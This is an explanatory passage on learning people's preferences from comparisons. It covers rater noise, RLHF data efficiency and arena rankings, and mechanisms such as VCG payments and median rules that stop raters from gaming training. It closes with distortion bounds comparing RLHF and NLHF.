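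The ranking formula assumes the same β for every place, so errors in the lower places distort what the assistant infers. Suppose Dana and Omar choose their favourites with β = 5 but order the remaining two dishes with β = 2. Dana then puts soup above fish only 69% of the time. An assistant that still assumes β = 5 would estimate the gap between those dishes as 0.16 instead of 0.4. If it takes the gap of 0.2 between curry and soup from her first places, it will estimate her utilities for curry, soup and fish as 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16. Omar's estimates are the same with curry and fish swapped, so soup appears to have a welfare of 0.64, and curry and fish 0.68 each. The assistant would therefore reject soup, the right compromise, because Dana and Omar were less careful when ordering their remaining dishes.

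Judging two options at a time can avoid some of these errors. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) showed 40 people videos of three robots moving through a crowd. The robots were the same system at three stages of training, so there was a correct order. One set of videos showed situations found by searching for those where two robots behaved most differently, and the other showed random situations.

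| Videos | Better robot in each pair identified | All three ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for contrast | 95% (114 of 120) | 65% (26 of 40) |
| Random | 54% (65 of 120) | 30% (12 of 40) |

With the contrasting videos, the 40 people made only six errors in total when comparing pairs. If each person judged three pairs, at least 34 got all of theirs right, yet only 26 gave the correct order. A computer could have worked out the right order from these answers for at least eight people who got it wrong. The choice of videos mattered more than the format, since people who saw random ones did little better than chance on pairs. The study measured how well people could recognise the better robot, which is easier to check than what they like.

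An assistant cannot check Dana's answers against a correct order, but it can see whether they agree with one another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes four tests and suggests what a failure of each would mean:

- Ask the same question again later. If the answer changes, the person may have no real opinion.
- Word the question differently. If that changes the answer, the person may be forming a preference on the spot.
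- Swap the order of the two options. If the person picks the same position both times, they may be confused about the task or not really trying.
- Ask several questions about the same underlying value. If the answers don't fit together, the person may have no position, or may hold a real one that hasn't settled yet.

Agreement between different people is harder to interpret. Two people with exactly Dana's utilities and β = 5 would agree on curry versus soup only 61% of the time, and on soup versus fish 79% of the time. Dana and Omar would often disagree because they want different things. A low agreement rate can come from careless raters, close options or real differences in taste. Repeating questions to the same person helps separate these causes, because slips usually don't persist the way differences in taste do.

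### Comparisons in the training of language models

Christiano also suggested training a system with a model that predicts people's choices, the method that language-model developers later settled on. He and his co-authors did this in 2017 with pairs of clips from simulated robots and video games. By 2022, language-model developers were asking raters to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, which are far from independent because they share the same few answers.

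Researchers have recently tried to get more from each choice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a training method that used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the results of a standard method that used 200,000. The standard method collected all its choices between answers from the starting model before training on any of them. The new method updated the language model after every 64 prompts, so later choices were between the better answers it had learned to give.

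It also selects which answers to compare. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and 100 small neural networks each predict which answer in a pair the rater would choose. The method picks the pair on which these predictions vary most. If two answers are identical, every network predicts 50% and the variation is zero, so the method avoids the useless questions that volume removal favours. In one example, the task is to say whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

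No people took part in the experiment. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model trained on real human choices, made every choice according to the Bradley–Terry formula. It also judged the results, so training and testing used the same preferences. A simulated rater doesn't tire, and subtle comparisons take it no more work than obvious ones. In another of the paper's examples, the most informative pair is two long answers that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning, and a person would need some time to choose between them. A tenfold reduction in choices might therefore mean a smaller reduction in hours of human work.

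Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would achieve with a million choices what the standard method would need a billion to achieve, a 1,000-fold gain. This projection extends the standard method's curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they tried, so it is much less certain than the tenfold gain. They suggest that when answers are too complex for a person to compare unaided, an AI system could explain why one is better and the person could check the explanation.

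### Side-by-side choices in products

Developers can also collect comparisons from people who are using the systems. On the website LMArena, visitors vote between the answers of two language models. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that the site's coding section alone has collected more than 800,000 votes. The site turns votes into Elo ratings, which were developed for chess and predict how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings. These ratings are in effect Bradley–Terry utilities on a different scale.

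*SWE-IF* compared these ratings with one automatic measure of whether the code works and another of whether it follows the user's instructions. A mixture of the two predicted the ratings best, but of the two alone, instruction following was the better predictor by one measure of correlation. A likely reason is that voters can see at a glance whether the code has the layout they asked for, while many bugs appear only when it runs. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running the code so that people can judge what it does.

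*Copilot Arena* (2025) shows developers two completions from different models in their code editor and lets them pick one. The system served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected over 11,000 judgements, or roughly one for every 400 suggestions. Its ranking of the models differed from those of existing tests, which the paper attributes to its more realistic tasks. Preferences were similar across programming languages but varied a lot between kinds of task, so a single ranking may hide which model suits a particular job.

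People who are busy working may pick whichever option comes first. Suppose Dana picks the top item without reading 40% of the time, and otherwise chooses between curry and soup as before. If curry is always second, she picks it only 44% of the time, and the assistant concludes that she prefers soup. If the assistant shuffles the order, she picks curry 64% of the time, which is lower than her true rate of 73% but still shows that she prefers curry. Shuffling turns the bias into random noise, and the assistant can estimate the amount of noise by counting how often she picks the top item.

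Programmers have to work with the completion they pick, so they have more reason to choose well than paid raters or visitors to a voting website.

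## Keeping comparisons truthful when raters have a stake in the outcome

Some raters have a lot at stake in the systems they help to train. A company may collect comparisons from its own customers, or members of a campaign group may sign up to rate answers about their cause. These people are principals as well as teachers, because what the system learns will affect them. They may gain by answering dishonestly when other raters want something different.

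In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method, developers pool all raters' comparisons, use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit one score to each possible reply, and train the model to write replies with high scores.

### How training combines people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this fit ranks options by their Borda count if every pair is equally likely to be compared. The best-fitting scores must reproduce the share of comparisons that each option wins. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against each rival, so it must also win a larger share of its comparisons, and that share is its Borda count rescaled.

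In the office of five, three people like curry best and two like soup best, yet soup wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and curry wins 6 of its 10. The fitted scores give soup a 58% chance of beating curry, although most of the office prefers curry. The three who prefer curry can reverse the result by claiming to prefer fish to soup, just as they could on a ballot.

Fitting a single score to each option can also override people who care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose 0.05 units of utility from reading about it and the other 20% gain 1. Mentioning the grant raises utility by 0.16 on average, but only 20% of customers prefer the answer that mentions it, so training removes it.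 No method that gives each option a single score can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it collects.

One method gives each option a range of scores, which shows where raters disagree. In a test on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the standard method preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to trick a model. A cautious version of the new method, which judged replies by the low end of their range, did so for 13%. The new method helps developers find disagreement, but raters can still gain by lying.

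### Gaining influence without a false answer

Dana can change the result even if she names the dish she prefers in every comparison. Suppose she and Omar are the only raters, with their original utilities and β = 5. The table shows the share of its comparisons that each dish wins.

| How they answer | Curry | Soup | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both make ordinary errors | 46.3% | 57.5% | 46.3% |
| Dana stops making errors | 54.2% | 53.7% | 42.1% |
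| Neither makes errors | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Dana makes no errors but always puts fish above soup | 54.2% | 28.7% | 67.1% |

When Dana stops making errors, curry narrowly overtakes soup, because she now answers like someone with much stronger preferences. If Omar does the same, all three dishes tie and the data no longer show which one is the compromise. But if Dana goes too far and starts claiming to prefer fish to soup, fish wins.

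*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to noisy answers, which reveal how strongly a rater prefers one option and so let the rater exaggerate. In the paper's model, the incentive to lie disappears if answers contain no errors. That conclusion must depend on how the model describes what raters want, since error-free raters in the office of five still gain by lying about the soup.

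### How much damage one rater can do

Some newer methods estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can manipulate these methods too.

In one of their examples, two raters each care about only one feature of a reply, say detail for the first and plain wording for the second. One reply scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on plain wording. If both raters answer honestly, the balanced reply wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike plain wording as much as she likes detail, the balanced reply's total drops to 0.5 and the detailed reply's stays at 0.75. The detailed reply then wins, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

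The loss can be far larger. Suppose ten raters each value an accurate reply at almost 0.1, and an eleventh wants a subtle plug for a product, worth 0.01 to them. One reply is accurate, and the other contains the plug and many bullet points, which no rater values. The eleventh rater answers every question as if bullet points were worth 1. The second reply then wins, and total welfare falls from almost 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in this way.

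The attack works because the ten honest raters use only a tenth of the scale, so one person can claim to care as much as all of them together. If the method gave everyone the same total weight, this lie would fail, but the one about plain wording could still succeed.

### Whether real raters do this

The evidence above is theoretical. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to lie from voting theory results on the Borda count, and Kleine Buening and colleagues construct their cases by hand. Neither paper measures how often real raters misreport. Tay's pranksters show that some people will manipulate a learning system, but they did it through conversation rather than through comparisons.

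Measurements of real raters have found that many answers are inconsistent. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is not lying, but an organised group could probably also shift results that depend this much on which raters are included.

### Charging people for their influence

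An assistant can reward honest answers by letting each person have their choice from a random pair, but only if people can receive separate prizes. Everyone shares a single trained model, so payments have to offset each person's influence on it. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, charges each person for the loss their report imposes on the others:

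charge = (most the others could have got without this person) − (what the others get from the chosen action)

Suppose Dana and Omar state what the shared lunch is worth to them in dollars:

| | Curry | Soup | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $6 | $4 | $0 |
| Omar | $0 | $4 | $6 |
| Total | $6 | $8 | $6 |

The assistant orders soup. Without Dana, it would have ordered fish, which is worth $6 to Omar, while the soup is worth $4 to him. Dana pays the $2 difference and keeps a net benefit of $2. If she instead claimed that curry was worth $10 to her, she would get the curry but have to pay $6, and her net benefit would be zero.

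She does best by reporting her true values, whatever Omar reports. Her net benefit is the dish's value to her, plus its reported value to Omar, minus an amount she cannot affect. She therefore wants the assistant to choose the dish with the highest total of these two values, and it does so if she reports truthfully.

The money has to leave the group, because if the assistant gave Omar's $2 to Dana, she would have a reason to change her report so that he paid more. After the charges, each is left with $2 a day, less than the $3 they would average by alternating curry and fish.

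### Working out the payments from comparisons

The rule needs a dollar value for every option, and few people can state one. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates the values from comparisons instead. Its example is an electricity grid operator that asks households to use less power for heating when supply is short. A household may not know what a colder room costs it in dollars, but it can say which of two reductions it would mind less.

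Here the operator pays the households. Suppose a cut of x kilowatt-hours costs a household 0.5x² dollars in discomfort, and the grid needs a cut of 2. Dana and Omar each cut 1, which costs each of them $0.50. Without Dana, Omar would have to cut 2, at a cost of $2. She saves him $1.50, so the operator pays her $1.50, and Omar gets the same. The operator spends $3 on cuts that cost the households $1. (The printed formula seems to allow the "without Dana" case to assign all the work to Dana, which would make her payment negative. The guarantee about taking part requires a version that leaves her out.)

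The method has four steps:

1. Choose K pairs of options for each household to compare.
2. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each household's answers separately, so that nobody can distort the estimate of somebody else's costs.
3. Choose the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost.
4. Calculate the payments from the same estimates.

Landolt and colleagues assume that a household's cost is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the size of the cut in each room. They choose the questions with D-optimal design, a statistical method that picks the pairs whose answers together narrow down the weights most. This method needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, however many options exist. With four features, that is at most ten pairs, which the operator repeats until it has K answers.

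No money depends on the individual answers while the operator is asking. Once it has them, three guarantees hold with high probability, up to an error ε that shrinks in proportion to d/√K:

- A household gains at most ε by lying, whatever the others do.
- An honest household loses at most ε by taking part.
- If all N households are honest, the total cost is at most about N × ε above the minimum.

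Quadrupling the number of questions halves the error. In a version for repeated use, the operator alternates between asking questions and acting on the answers, and it acts for longer each time. The bound on the average gain from lying is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds.

Landolt and colleagues simulated households that together had to cut 15 kilowatt-hours and whose true weights were between 0.1 and 0.5. One household answered as if its weights were higher or lower than they were. The table shows the most that household gained, in dollars, in any run after 1,000 questions. "Pay-as-bid" means the operator pays each household its own estimated cost.

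| Change in the weights it claimed | Pay-as-bid | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Exaggerating is profitable under pay-as-bid but earns almost nothing under VCG. However, few households would answer 1,000 questions, and lying could still be profitable under VCG if they answered far fewer. The method also assumes that the operator knows β. Because the questions involve no differences in payment, the dollar scale depends entirely on the assumed β. Assuming half the true value would roughly double every payment.

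### Whether payment is practical and fair

The calculations are manageable for a grid operator but harder for a language model, because they require working out what the system would have done without each rater. With 1,000 raters, that could mean 1,000 extra training runs unless there is a good approximation. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments do not balance and may be expensive for whoever runs the scheme.

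Groups can also cheat together. If Dana and a friend both claim that curry is worth $100 to them, the assistant would still order curry if either claim were removed, so neither pays anything. A campaign group that recruits its members as raters could do the same.

Wealth raises a different problem. Suppose Omar is much richer than Dana and parts with $10 as easily as she parts with $1. He enjoys his lunch no more than before, but he would now pay $40 for soup and $60 for fish. Fish then has the highest total, at $60, against $44 for soup and $6 for curry. Omar pays $6 and has fish every day, while Dana pays nothing and gets a lunch worth nothing to her. Both have reported honestly, and the rule has maximised the total they would pay, but that total no longer measures their welfare.

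The assistant could correct for this by counting each of Omar's dollars as ten cents. Soup would win again, and Dana would pay $2 and Omar $20. Reporting honestly would still be each person's best strategy, as long as the weights don't depend on the answers. But the assistant would have to know how much a dollar is worth to each person, and everyone would have a reason to appear poor.

Giving everyone an equal allowance of artificial credits would avoid this difference in wealth. But if people can't spend the credits on anything else, they have no reason to save them, and the charges stop deterring exaggeration. Payment therefore seems best suited to cases like the electricity market, where the costs are already largely financial and the stakes are small. It would be much harder to defend for a public assistant that answers questions about health or politics, because richer people could buy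 more influence over what it tells everyone.

Bonuses for careful work do not raise this problem, but they serve a different purpose. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes bonuses and random audits to keep annotators checking an AI system's output. In its main model, effort is proportional to the bonus multiplied by the chance of an audit. This suits raters who might otherwise not bother, but does little about those who care too much about the result, because an auditor has no correct answer to compare with a rater's stated preference on a matter of taste.

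### A training rule without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a rule that keeps raters honest without payments. They first prove that with k raters, any rule under which raters never gain by lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof builds on Gibbard's theorems. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all value the same second choice at almost 1. The second choice is worth almost 10 in total, but a rule that picks one rater's favourite achieves only 1.

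Their proof for lotteries does not cover truthful rules that use more than a rater's first choice. For example, a rule that tosses a coin between a random rater's top two options would select the compromise half the time, because every rater ranks it second. Moving the compromise further down everyone's list appears to repair the proof. The limit matters only when options outnumber raters, because a uniform draw from m options is truthful and guarantees 1/m of the best welfare if nobody gives an option a negative value. A language model has far more possible replies than raters, so the limit matters there.

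To do better, they accept a rule that is only approximately truthful and make a strong assumption about the system. The rule is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. For each rater, estimate how much weight they give to each feature of a reply, using only their own answers.
2. Work out a range of weights that fit those answers reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the ranges.
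4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration here, as it did on the spiciness scale. If five raters give brevity weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the median stays at 0.2 even if the last rater reports 5 instead of 0.6.

If the system can adjust every feature independently, for instance by making replies shorter without making them less detailed, it does best to push each feature as far as possible in the direction the median rater favours. With perfect estimates, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and nobody can gain by lying in a vote between two outcomes. Real features often conflict, and then this guarantee does not apply.

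Raters may still gain something by lying, because estimation errors can tip a median from just above zero to just below it. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers per rater. It also depends on how well the questions cover everything the system might do, because a liar might push the system towards any behaviour, whereas ordinary training needs good data only about the best behaviour.

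The rule's loss of welfare per rater, compared with the best behaviour, is at most of this order:

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first part of the bound comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The second part comes from estimation errors and grows with k. If the number of raters rose from 10 to 100, each would have to give 100 times as many answers to keep the second part the same. Even if all the raters want the same thing, the bound is k times worse than for a single rater. The bound is an upper limit, so actual losses may be smaller.

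The first part, that more raters bring the median closer to the average, also holds only if the two coincide in the population. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the supporting lemma more broadly, but the Pell Grant example contradicts it. In that example, the average weight on grant information is 0.16 and the median is −0.05, however many customers answer. The median rule would remove the information, just as ordinary training does. Averaging would keep it but would also reward exaggeration.

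### What honest answers still lose

Even if everyone answers honestly, training can miss the option with the highest welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much welfare different methods can lose. It measures this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best welfare to the welfare achieved. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the developer has unlimited data.

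They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which treats the pooled comparisons as the two-player game that Christiano proposed and trains the system to play it as well as possible. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation gives the same results as RLHF.

The distortion of NLHF is exactly:

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

If the developer does not limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number. For large β, it is at least about β, twice as high as for NLHF.

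| β | Chance of choosing a worthless option over a perfect one | NLHF | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The worst case gets worse as people make fewer errors, because the information about how much they care comes from their errors. The guarantees that allow for errors do not depend on the number of options, unlike those for rankings without errors.

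No method can improve on NLHF's figure if each person answers only one question. Suppose β = 5 and a fifth of users value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.1. Answers then split evenly on every pair of replies, because the minority's strong preference for A offsets the majority's weak preference against it. The data therefore can't distinguish A from the other replies, although A is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any of them.

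Showing people more replies at once would help in this case. If they chose the best of three, they would pick A 38% of the time and each of the others 31%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and co-authors, who showed that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences among raters and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. The method also has to use the extra information. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for RLHF and NLHF does not improve when each person answers several questions.

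The difference between the two methods widens when the developer keeps the model close to its original behaviour, as is usual. Suppose β = 5 again and there are three replies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 97.5% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 2.5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

C is the best reply, but the original model hardly ever writes it and training cannot make it much more common, so the choice is between A and B. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, RLHF scores A and B by how often they beat C. B beats C 3.1% of the time and A does 3.0% of the time, so RLHF gives B the higher score, although B is worth only about an eighth as much as A. NLHF compares A with B directly, and A wins 71% of the time.

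In the worst case, the loss from RLHF grows exponentially with β, while NLHF keeps the guarantee in the formula. If developers choose which pairs to compare less evenly, RLHF's loss has no upper limit. But these examples rely on people comparing a very different mix of replies from the one the model writes. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own replies, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's loss can be in that case.

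The same concern applies to public leaderboards. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, fits one score per model to votes from people with different needs, so its top model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so some pairs of models are compared more often than others.

NLHF is no safer against strategic raters. When Dana stops making errors, curry beats soup in 56% of the pooled answers and fish in 52%, so NLHF switches from soup to curry too. Its guarantee also covers only the average user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a particular group of users can do much worse, and asks whether one system can give such a guarantee to many overlapping groups at once.
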